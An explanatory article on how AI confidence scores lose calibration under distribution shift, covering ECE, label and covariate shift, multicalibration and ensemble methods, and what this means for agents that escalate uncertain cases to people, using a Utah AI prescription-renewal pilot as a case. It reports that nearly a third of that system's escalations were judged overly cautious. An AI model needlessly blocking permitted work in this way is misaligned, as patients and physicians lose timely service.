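# How model confidence breaks down under distribution shift, and what that means for AI agents that decide when to ask for help

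## Calibration, distribution shift and the rule "act when confident, ask when not"

Some automated systems settle routine cases alone and escalate the rest to a person. Designers often base escalation on a confidence score. The system acts when the score for its answer is high enough and asks a person when it is not. This is safe only if answers with high scores are also very likely to be right. Statisticians call this agreement between confidence and accuracy calibration. It tends to weaken under distribution shift, when the cases a system meets in use differ from those on which its makers trained or tuned it.

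Since January 2026, an agent built by Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for chronic conditions in Utah, under an agreement in which the state relaxes some of its rules. Patients verify their identity, photograph the old label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the system finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), it sends the request to a physician instead when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", when the information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also call in a physician, regardless of what the system computes.

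The agreement's thresholds need not be probabilities, though Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a system designed to escalate uncertain cases. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a purer version of the rule. Its prescribing agent uses self-triggered escalation, meaning that it compares its confidence with a threshold, and that comparison alone decides whether a clinician sees the case.

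Physicians still checked every case during the first five months of the Utah pilot, so they reviewed both the system's recommendations and its escalations. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review. Company data for January to September, cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), show that the AI completed fewer than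 600 of 2,317 requests.

These are averages over the patients who happened to apply, so they give little idea of how the system would handle a patient unlike any of them. The rule matters most for such patients because the system probably makes more errors on them, yet nobody has checked the score that triggers the hand-over in these cases. Its scores have been compared with outcomes only on familiar cases, where it is mostly right. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few similar cases, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain with any amount of data, as when the evidence supports several treatments equally. They surveyed 136 U.S. prescribers, most of whom would not permit autonomous prescribing without a confidence-based escalation mechanism. When a case reached them because the model lacked experience, the clinicians leaned towards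 seeing no AI recommendation at all.

### Calibration

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to an answer or action and that stands for the probability of its being right. Write c for the score and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the answer is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard definition of a calibrated score:

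Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the score takes.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration describes groups of answers, so one wrong answer at 90% confidence is little evidence of miscalibration, while ten wrong out of twenty would be strong evidence.

The usual check sorts cases into groups with similar scores and plots each group's accuracy against its average score. This plot is a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence (accuracy falls short of the score) and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

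ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy of group − average score of group|

Take 100 invented cases in three groups.

| Average score | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07, which sounds tolerable but understates the risk if the agent acts alone on every case in the 0.95 group and escalates the others. Based on the scores, the operator would expect two or three errors among those 50 cases, but there are seven. The ECE averages that gap with smaller gaps in cases that a person would have looked at anyway.

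Averages over a whole workload can be even more misleading. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested language models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments, and used how often each model escalated to infer the accuracy it was in effect assuming. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, this inferred accuracy averaged 80%, against a true accuracy of 78%. On individual sets of cases, though, it ranged from 38 points too low, among the loans, to 27 points too high, among the comments. An operator who checked only the overall figure would have called the model well calibrated, and been wrong as soon as the mix of tasks changed.

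Miscalibration can also make the rule useless by causing an agent to ask for help almost every time. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) describes a controller that chooses among many configurations of the software around a language-model agent. The controller's confidence was the softmax score of the option it chose. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and with so many options sharing that total, even the highest score was small. Confidence was therefore low in nearly every episode, whether or not the episode succeeded, and the ECE was 0.607. A threshold on that score would have sent nearly everything to a person.

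Lin and colleagues point out that the value of ECE depends on how many groups the analyst makes and on whether the groups have equal width or equal size, and that these choices can reverse a ranking of methods. ECE also fails to detect one kind of problem no matter how the groups are chosen.

### Discrimination

A model that is right on 80 of 100 questions and reports 0.80 confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. A threshold below 0.80 accepts every answer, including the 20 errors, and a threshold above 0.80 sends all 100 questions to a person. The model lacks discrimination, meaning that its scores don't rank right answers above wrong ones.

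The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking. The flat model gets 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

A second model, also right on 80 of 100 answers, ranks its answers well but is overconfident. It gives a score of 0.99 to 70 answers, of which 68 are right, and 0.92 to the other 30, of which only 12 are right. Its AUROC is 0.875, but its ECE is 0.169, mostly because the answers scored 0.92 are right only 40% of the time. An escalation threshold of 0.90 would let all 20 errors through, while a threshold of 0.95 would let through two.

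The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome, and it needs no groups:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, cᵢ the score of case i, and yᵢ is 1 or 0 as before. Lower is better. Statisticians call it a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that on average only the true probability gets the best result. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, a score of 0.8 costs 0.16 on average, whereas a score of 1 costs 0.20. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, set out, the Brier score splits into parts:

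Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both toy models). Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is larger when the scores separate easy cases from hard ones. Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gap between each group's score and its accuracy, so despite the name, a large value is bad.

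| | Flat model | Overconfident ranker |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.169 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.069 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.081 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.173 |

The flat model has a slightly better Brier score, but the ranker is the better choice because its fault can be fixed. Given some cases with known answers, an engineer can recalibrate it by relabeling 0.99 as 0.97 and 0.92 as 0.40. Here, that would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to about 0.091. Recalibration can't improve the flat model, because it gives every case the same confidence. The fix works only if the cases with known answers resemble the cases to come.

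### Chow's reject option

The rule goes back to work on machines that read printed characters. In 1957, C. K. Chow described a recogniser that could decline to name a character. In 1970, he showed that the best trade-off between errors and refusals is to refuse whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold. This is called the reject option. His analysis makes the strong assumption that the probabilities are known.

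Later work on selective classification keeps the threshold but requires only a score that ranks cases sensibly. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among them. (In conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers, coverage means the share of sets that contain the right one.) For the overconfident ranker, a threshold of 0.95 gives 70% coverage at a selective risk of about 3%, and a threshold of 0.90 gives full coverage at 20%. The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with using a person's time. Learning to defer, a further extension, also uses the human expert's error rate in training.

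Many systems have no way to abstain. LaRocco and colleagues point to a 2021 review of four widely cited medical models in use, none of which could abstain.

### Distribution shift

All the numbers in the two toy models hold for cases from the same source as the 100 in the sample. Three kinds of change break that condition.

Covariate shift changes which inputs occur, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, an app trained to name birds from photographs taken in full daylight might start to receive photographs taken at dusk.

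Label shift changes how common each answer is, but not what the cases with that answer look like. For example, a clinic might tune a questionnaire about coughs in July and still use it in January. People with flu describe the same symptoms as before, but a much larger share of the people with coughs have flu.

Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. For example, if a shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, software that learned to refuse refund requests on day 45 should now approve them.

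Real shifts seldom fit neatly into one type. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It did well on data from the hospital where it was trained and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Another hospital may have different machines, different patients and a different proportion of them ill, all at once. Saria and Subbaswamy add that a tool can cause a shift itself, when people change their practice because of it.

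In-distribution cases could plausibly have come from the same source as the training or tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are unlike that data, but there is no sharp border between the two. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on rotated versions. Accuracy fell as the rotation grew, for every method they tried. A digit tilted by a few degrees is not really a new kind of input, and one lying on its side arguably is, but no particular angle marks the change. The correct answer can also become doubtful, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The researchers also tested the networks on images from a separate collection, Not-MNIST, which were clearly OOD because no digit was the right answer.

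Saria and Subbaswamy call out-of-distribution examples "in some sense" far away from the known data, a fair qualification because the distance depends on how someone chooses to measure it. Their two tests for a single new case are whether it lies close to training examples and whether the model was accurate on the nearest ones. A case can pass the first test and fail the second if it lies close to training examples that the model got wrong.

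For an agent with an escalation rule, it also matters which data serve as the reference, because a request may be typical of the training data and still be unlike the cases used to check the scores and set the threshold. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study in which its system's treatment plans aligned with those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care telehealth consultations, whereas the pilot renews long-standing prescriptions for chronic illness. The 99.2% figure may well carry over to renewals, as may any confidence score tuned on the urgent-care cases, but the study cannot establish that either does. When Ovadia and colleagues tuned their networks' scores on held-out data, the scores stayed well calibrated on new data from the same source but lost that calibration as the data shifted.

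## Why a calibrated score becomes wrong when the inputs change

A model is calibrated for a particular population of cases. It computes its score from the input alone, so the same photograph or patient record gets the same score wherever it comes from. But the accuracy that the score should match also depends on which other cases come in and how common each right answer is, and both can change while the model stays the same.

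### One score, two kinds of case

Write r(x) for the probability that the model's answer to input x is right. Many different inputs receive the same score p. The accuracy at p is the average of r(x) over all of them, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = Σ Pr(x | c = p) × r(x), summed over all inputs x with score p.

Covariate shift leaves r(x) alone but changes the weights, Pr(x | c = p), and the average usually moves with them.

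Take the bird app again, and suppose its makers tuned it on many daylight photographs and a few from dusk. Look only at the photographs to which it gives a score of 0.9. Its answers are right for 95% of the daylight ones and 65% of the dusk ones. With five daylight photographs to every dusk one, the score is exactly calibrated:

(5/6) × 0.95 + (1/6) × 0.65 = 0.90

In winter, more people take their photographs after work, and among those with a score of 0.9 there are now two from dusk for every one from daylight:

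(1/3) × 0.95 + (2/3) × 0.65 = 0.75

The app is as accurate on each kind of photograph as it was before, and it still outputs 0.9, but users now get 25 wrong names in every 100 instead of 10. Checking it again on the old tuning data would not reveal the problem. If the dusk photographs had disappeared instead, accuracy at 0.9 would have risen to 95% and the app would have been underconfident.

The size of the change follows from the same formula. Let w(x) be the factor by which an input's share of the cases at score p has grown. Then

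new accuracy − old accuracy = covariance of w(x) and r(x) among the old cases at score p.

The daylight share fell from 5/6 to 1/3, a factor of 0.4, and the dusk share rose from 1/6 to 2/3, a factor of 4. The covariance between these factors and accuracy is (5/6)(0.4 − 1)(0.95 − 0.90) + (1/6)(4 − 1)(0.65 − 0.90) = −0.15, which equals the drop in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.75. Accuracy at a given score therefore falls when inputs on which the model is less accurate than the score become more common. This is probably the usual case, since models often learn least about inputs that were rare in training.

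When w and r are unrelated, the accuracy at each score doesn't change. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift the accuracy at each score stays the same if and only if the average true probability over the inputs with that score stays the same. This condition is much weaker than requiring the inputs themselves to stay the same. In their example, the input is a single number x, whose distribution shifts from a bell curve around −0.5 to one around +0.5. The model gives one of two classes a score of 1 − x²/4, while its true probability is 1 − |x|/2. The inputs −1 and +1 both get a score of 0.75, and both have a true probability of 0.5, so the accuracy at 0.75 is 50% however the balance between them changes. The model is equally overconfident before and after the shift, because the relation between score and accuracy stays the same whether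 or not the model was well calibrated to begin with.

Covariate shift would not harm calibration if a model's score equaled r(x) for every input, because inputs with the same score would then all be equally difficult. *Shift Happens* (2021) makes the related point that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that falls short of the best possible one, even though the probabilities the classifier is trained to estimate do not change.

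### Label shift multiplies the odds

Label shift causes more trouble because it changes the true probability of each class given an input. Even a classifier with perfect probabilities for the old population needs a correction for the new one, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates with simulated data.

The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. For a patient with symptoms x, the odds of flu are

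Pr(flu | x) ÷ Pr(not flu | x) = [Pr(x | flu) ÷ Pr(x | not flu)] × [Pr(flu) ÷ Pr(not flu)].

The first bracket describes how flu patients and other patients present themselves. Under label shift it stays fixed by definition. Only the second bracket changes, the odds of flu before anyone looks at the symptoms, which statisticians call the base-rate odds. Dividing the new equation by the old one leaves

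new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the adjustment in this form. Suppose that 20% of the clinic's coughing patients have flu in July and 50% in January. The base-rate odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so every patient's odds of flu must be multiplied by 4. The questionnaire software's makers calibrated it in July, so its scores don't include this increase. The table gives four possible outputs.

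| Software's probability of flu | Its answer | Confidence in that answer | Right in July | Right in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | flu | 0.90 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.60 | flu | 0.60 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.20 | not flu | 0.80 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.10 | not flu | 0.90 | 90% | 69% |

In the second row, a probability of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. The same shift has made the software underconfident when it answers "flu" and overconfident when it answers "not flu". An agent that acts alone above 0.85 would send the 0.60 cases to a doctor, although it is now right about 86% of them. It would also send home the patients in the last row, almost a third of whom have flu.

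According to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is true of the AUROC that measures how well the software ranks patients with flu above patients without it, because the scores within each group are distributed as before. But escalation depends on ranking right answers above wrong ones, and label shift can make that ranking worse. In July, answers with a confidence of 0.90 were more reliable than answers with 0.60, but in January a "not flu" at 0.90 is less reliable than a "flu" at 0.60.

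Multiplying the odds also carries over any error already in the score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that the error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. If the software gives 0.04 to patients whose true July probability is 0.02, it is wrong by two points. After the correction it would give 0.14 where the truth is 0.08, an error about three times as large. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) therefore advises calibrating on the old data first, since classifiers are often overconfident even there.

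### What the new inputs cannot settle

After deployment, an operator usually sees the inputs immediately but learns the right answers late or never. How much the operator can infer from the inputs alone depends on what they are willing to assume.

Suppose the clinic records only one symptom, fever. In July, 16 of the 20 flu patients and 16 of the 80 other patients had a fever. By January, the share of patients with a fever has risen from 32% to 50%. Label shift could explain the rise. If 80% of flu patients and 20% of the others still have a fever, then the new flu share q must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5, so half the patients have flu. Covariate shift could also explain it. In that case, more people with a fever are coming in, but a patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as in July.

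| | July | January, under label shift | January, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Flu among patients with a fever | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Flu among patients without a fever | 6% | 20% | 6% |

The operator sees only the first row. If the software answers "not flu" to every patient without a fever, at a confidence of 0.94, the score is still calibrated under covariate shift, but only 80% of those answers are right under label shift. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) generalize this example with two overlapping bell curves and show that any method that correctly estimates a classifier's error under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

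Either assumption, if true, is enough to determine how accurate the scores are on the new inputs. Covariate shift requires that the chance of each answer given the input stays the same, and that every new input is of a kind that also occurred in the old data. In the bird example, accuracy at 0.9 cannot fall below 65% as long as every photograph is of one of the two known kinds, but accuracy on infrared photographs could be anything. Under label shift, an operator can work out the new base rates from the inputs, as in the equation for q, provided that the mix of inputs differs from one answer to another. Methods exist for correcting scores under either assumption, but they depend on that assumption being true.

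Concept shift has no such assumption to offer, because it consists of the very change that the inputs do not record. Suppose that, at the shop with the longer returns period, requests made between day 31 and day 60 are 10% of the total both before and after the change. The software made no mistakes under the old policy. It now refuses 10% of customers wrongly, with the same high confidence as ever, and the stream of requests may look exactly as it did the month before. (In practice customers might hear of the change and send more late requests, but so might customers of a shop that had changed nothing.)

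A standard bound in learning theory separates what an operator can measure here from what is out of reach. In the form that Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives it:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy measures how far the new inputs differ from the old ones in ways that matter to the model, and unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate it. λ is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in a chosen family could achieve. For the shop, the error on old cases is 0, and the discrepancy is also 0 because the requests have not changed. But any rule that handles a day-45 request correctly under one policy handles it wrongly under the other, so λ is 0.10, which equals the software's new error rate. Stavropoulos proves that a different training objective can remove the first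 term from the bound. The λ term is unavoidable in the worst case, and estimating it generally requires labels from the new conditions.

More unlabeled inputs from the new population do not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two new populations that have identical inputs and are both compatible with the same labeled old data. In one, some of the cases in a certain region belong to class c, and in the other none do. A rule that never sees new labels must treat both populations alike, so to be reliable in both it has to list c as a possible answer in that region, even in the population where c never occurs there. More inputs give a better estimate of how common the region is, but not of which labels occur in it. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a similar case, where a learner has to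 choose which of two input features to rely on. The two possible populations differ only in their labels, so no amount of labeled old data and unlabeled new data can show which feature to choose.

These results concern the worst case, and real shifts are often milder. Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy as the share of new cases whose confidence exceeded a threshold chosen on old data. On benchmarks with corrupted images, new subpopulations and other shifts, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They add that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts. An operator with only unlabeled inputs cannot tell whether the current shift is one of them.

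The same gap affects systems that pass hard cases to a larger model instead of a person. Deferral by confidence can fail when the probability of each answer given the input changes, even if the first model's probabilities were reasonable for its training data (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*).

### Confidence far from the training data

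In the examples so far, the model gives sensible scores for the population it was tuned on. But many neural networks give unsupported high scores to inputs unlike any of their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large and common class of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a component that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For any given input, some of a network's units are on and the others are off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network does nothing but multiply and add, so the output for each class k is a linear function of the input:

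f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and each region has its own v_k and a_k.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because each region is convex, the line cannot return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the output for each class k changes at a constant rate, v_k · x, as α grows. One class has the highest rate, so its lead over every other class grows linearly with α.

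Softmax turns such a lead into a probability. With two classes and a lead of m, the leading class gets 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m)). A lead of 2 gives 0.88, a lead of 4 gives 0.98, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. As α grows, confidence approaches 1, whichever class is ahead, though it may dip while the line is still crossing regions.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k within a region, since otherwise neither class's output could grow faster than the other's. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The result holds for almost every direction, and it also covers convolutional and residual networks, leaky ReLUs and the usual forms of pooling. It requires inputs that can grow without limit. If a network trained on meters received a table of measurements in millimeters, every input would be 1,000 times larger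 unless something upstream rescaled it. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

To find out how much scaling is needed, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers cut the values back to that range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

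Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides all outputs by a constant T, doesn't help, because the lead m becomes m/T, which still grows without limit. Rejecting inputs with low scores doesn't help either, because these inputs score above any threshold. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the median factor to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits. For photographs of a hundred kinds of object it stayed at 9.9, although none of those images kept high confidence after the researchers cut the values back.

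Some networks do not become overconfident far from their training data. A radial basis function network computes its outputs from the distance between the input and each training example, and each example's contribution shrinks towards zero as that distance grows. Far from all the examples, the outputs are nearly equal, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. The overconfidence therefore comes from outputs that keep growing linearly away from the training data, not from softmax alone.

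### Calibration within every subgroup

The bird app's score of 0.9 became wrong because it covered two kinds of photograph that the app identified with different accuracy. If the app had given 0.95 to the daylight photographs and 0.65 to the dusk ones, a change in the mix could not have made either score wrong.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a definition. A predictor is multicalibrated with respect to a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each of them. The groups may overlap, and there can be very many. The researchers were concerned about fairness. A lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's low average probability of repaying a loan. Those scores would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn away members who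 would repay.

The same property protects against shift. Suppose that within each group g, cases with score p are right a share p of the time, and that the new population mixes the groups in different proportions. If the groups do not overlap and together cover all cases, the new accuracy at p is

Σ (new share of group g at score p) × p = p,

because the shares add up to 1. What the new shares are makes no difference, and nobody needs to know them in advance. *HappyMap* (2023) describes the general result, due to Kim and colleagues, under the name "universal adaptability". Under covariate shift, the guarantee holds for a population nobody has seen, as long as the ratio of new to old frequencies is one of the functions that the training covered. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends it to ratios that lie close to the covered functions.

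The guarantee does not cover changes inside a group. If the app is calibrated for dusk photographs as a whole, and its users start to photograph owls at dusk instead of gulls, the score can become wrong again. Adding more and smaller groups can only partly solve this problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which no small sample can provide. They therefore include only groups that are large enough and that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

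The paper's first, rough upper bound on the number of labeled cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows as 1/γ⁶, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving that share multiplies the bound by 64, though the paper later improves the bound. Finding a multicalibrated predictor can also be computationally intractable for rich classes of rules, because it is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule in a given class that does slightly better than chance on noisy data.

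The people who build the system have to decide beforehand what kinds of groups could matter, and they need enough labeled cases from each. They may have no cases from a group they didn't foresee, or the inputs may not show which cases belong to it. For example, if phones brighten dusk photographs until they look like daylight ones, the app can't score the two kinds differently. A change in the mix of dusk and daylight photographs then changes the chance of being right for the same image, which makes it concept shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) names missing variables as a common source of concept shift in tabular data. The paper extends multicalibration to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the input, and shows that this amounts to looking for a relation that holds across all the environments considered.

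*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proposes a simpler form of the same search, requiring the model to be calibrated separately in each of several training domains. For the X-ray model that failed at other hospitals, this would mean collecting labeled images from several hospitals and calibrating on each one. This is practical to test because standard tools can measure calibration in each domain. Whether the calibration holds at a new hospital depends on whether that hospital differs from the others in the same ways they differ from each other.

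## Softmax scores, ensembles and Bayesian approximations measured under shift

Few developers have labeled data from several hospitals to calibrate on. Most have one training set and use a standard method to turn a network's outputs into a confidence score. Some methods use a single network, while others average several in the hope that they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which would lower the score.

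### How each method produces a score

The simplest confidence score is the largest softmax probability. Ideally, an unfamiliar input would produce similar outputs for all classes and therefore a low maximum. But training only encourages high probabilities for the right answers on the training examples. It doesn't directly constrain the outputs elsewhere, so they can grow, and Hein and colleagues proved that they do far from the training data.

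Temperature scaling divides each class's output f_k(x) by a constant T before the softmax step, so that class k gets the probability

p_k(x; T) = exp(f_k(x) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(f_j(x) ÷ T), summed over all classes j.

Plain softmax is the case T = 1. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with different confidence. To fit T, an engineer sets aside N labeled examples that the network did not train on and chooses the T that makes their right answers most likely. This means minimizing

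−(1/N) Σ log p_yᵢ(xᵢ; T),

where yᵢ is the right class for example i.

Suppose a two-class model always gives its chosen class a logit lead of 4 and is right 80% of the time. Its softmax score is 0.98. The best temperature is about 2.9, which lowers the score to 0.80. If accuracy falls to 60% on new inputs while the lead stays at 4, the score is still 0.80. A temperature of 9.9 would correct it, but the engineer would need labeled cases from the new conditions to find that value.

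A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and the same training data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order, so training leads them to different solutions. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their softmax probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y | x), summed over the M members.

On a strange input, three of an ensemble's five members might give "cat" a probability of 0.95 while the other two give "dog" 0.95. The average for "cat" is then 0.59, which is below most thresholds. But if all five wrongly give "cat" 0.95, the ensemble's score is also 0.95, and networks with the same design and training data can easily make the same mistake. An ensemble of M members also takes M times as much computation and memory as one network. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports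 that in the original work on the method, five members already gave a significant improvement and more than ten added little.

Bayesian methods average over a whole distribution of networks. The designer first chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data come in. The training data D turn it into a posterior, which favors weights w that fit the data. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

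p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Many different sets of weights can explain the training data about equally well. If they give different answers to an unfamiliar input, their average prediction should be uncertain. Averaging over all possible weights requires an integral that is too hard to compute for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout takes the least compute to train. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and averages the results. If an answer depends on a few particular units, it should change from run to run, and confidence should fall. However, the designer sets the dropout rate, which is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The runs also share one set of weights, so they may all produce the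 same wrong answer.

Variational inference replaces each weight with a bell curve and adjusts the curves' means and widths until they approximate the posterior. A weight that the data barely constrain should get a wide curve, which makes the outputs vary on inputs where that weight matters. The usual version treats the weights as independent, so it misses cases where weights fit the data only in combination, and it tends to cover only the region around a single solution.

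SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records the weights at many points late in ordinary training, fits a Gaussian to them, and samples networks from it. The samples should spread out most in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit to the training data. But they all lie near the path of one training run, so SWAG can miss very different networks that fit the training data equally well.

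### The 2019 benchmark

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared all of these methods except SWAG. They also included versions of dropout and variational inference that take less computation because they randomize only the network's last layer. Their ensembles had ten members.

The handwritten digits, from the MNIST collection, were shifted sideways by growing amounts as well as rotated. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered digits but the best Brier score on strongly altered ones, because it made fewer confident errors. Most methods made high-confidence predictions on the letters in Not-MNIST.

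The main image tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. For text, they trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. For advertising, they predicted whether a user would click, using 37 million records from the company Criteo. They simulated shift by replacing the values of categorical features with random ones, more often at each step, which resembles categories appearing and disappearing over time.

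Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distorted versions of the images and the ad data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ads, median | Ads, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
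| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |

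Under small shifts, temperature scaling could be better calibrated than an ensemble. At the lower quartile for CIFAR-10, where distortion did little harm to the scores, its ECE was 0.022 and the ensemble's was 0.031. At the upper quartile, the ensemble did better, with an ECE of 0.110 against 0.180 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling was still better than plain softmax on both sets of images.

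On the ad data, temperature scaling was worse than plain softmax at every quartile and also had a worse Brier score. A temperature below 1 would have this effect because it raises every confidence score, which helps a model that is underconfident on familiar data but does harm once the model's accuracy falls.

Ensembles had the best results overall, but not on every measure. Dropout had a slightly lower median ECE on CIFAR-10. At most levels of shift on the ad data, ensembles had the best Brier score and were best at ranking clicks above non-clicks, but their ECE was a little worse than that of plain softmax. Dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once the researchers had randomized more than 60% of the categorical values. Variational inference was hard to get working on large problems. The researchers report no results for it on ImageNet, and it did badly on the ad data at every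 level of shift.

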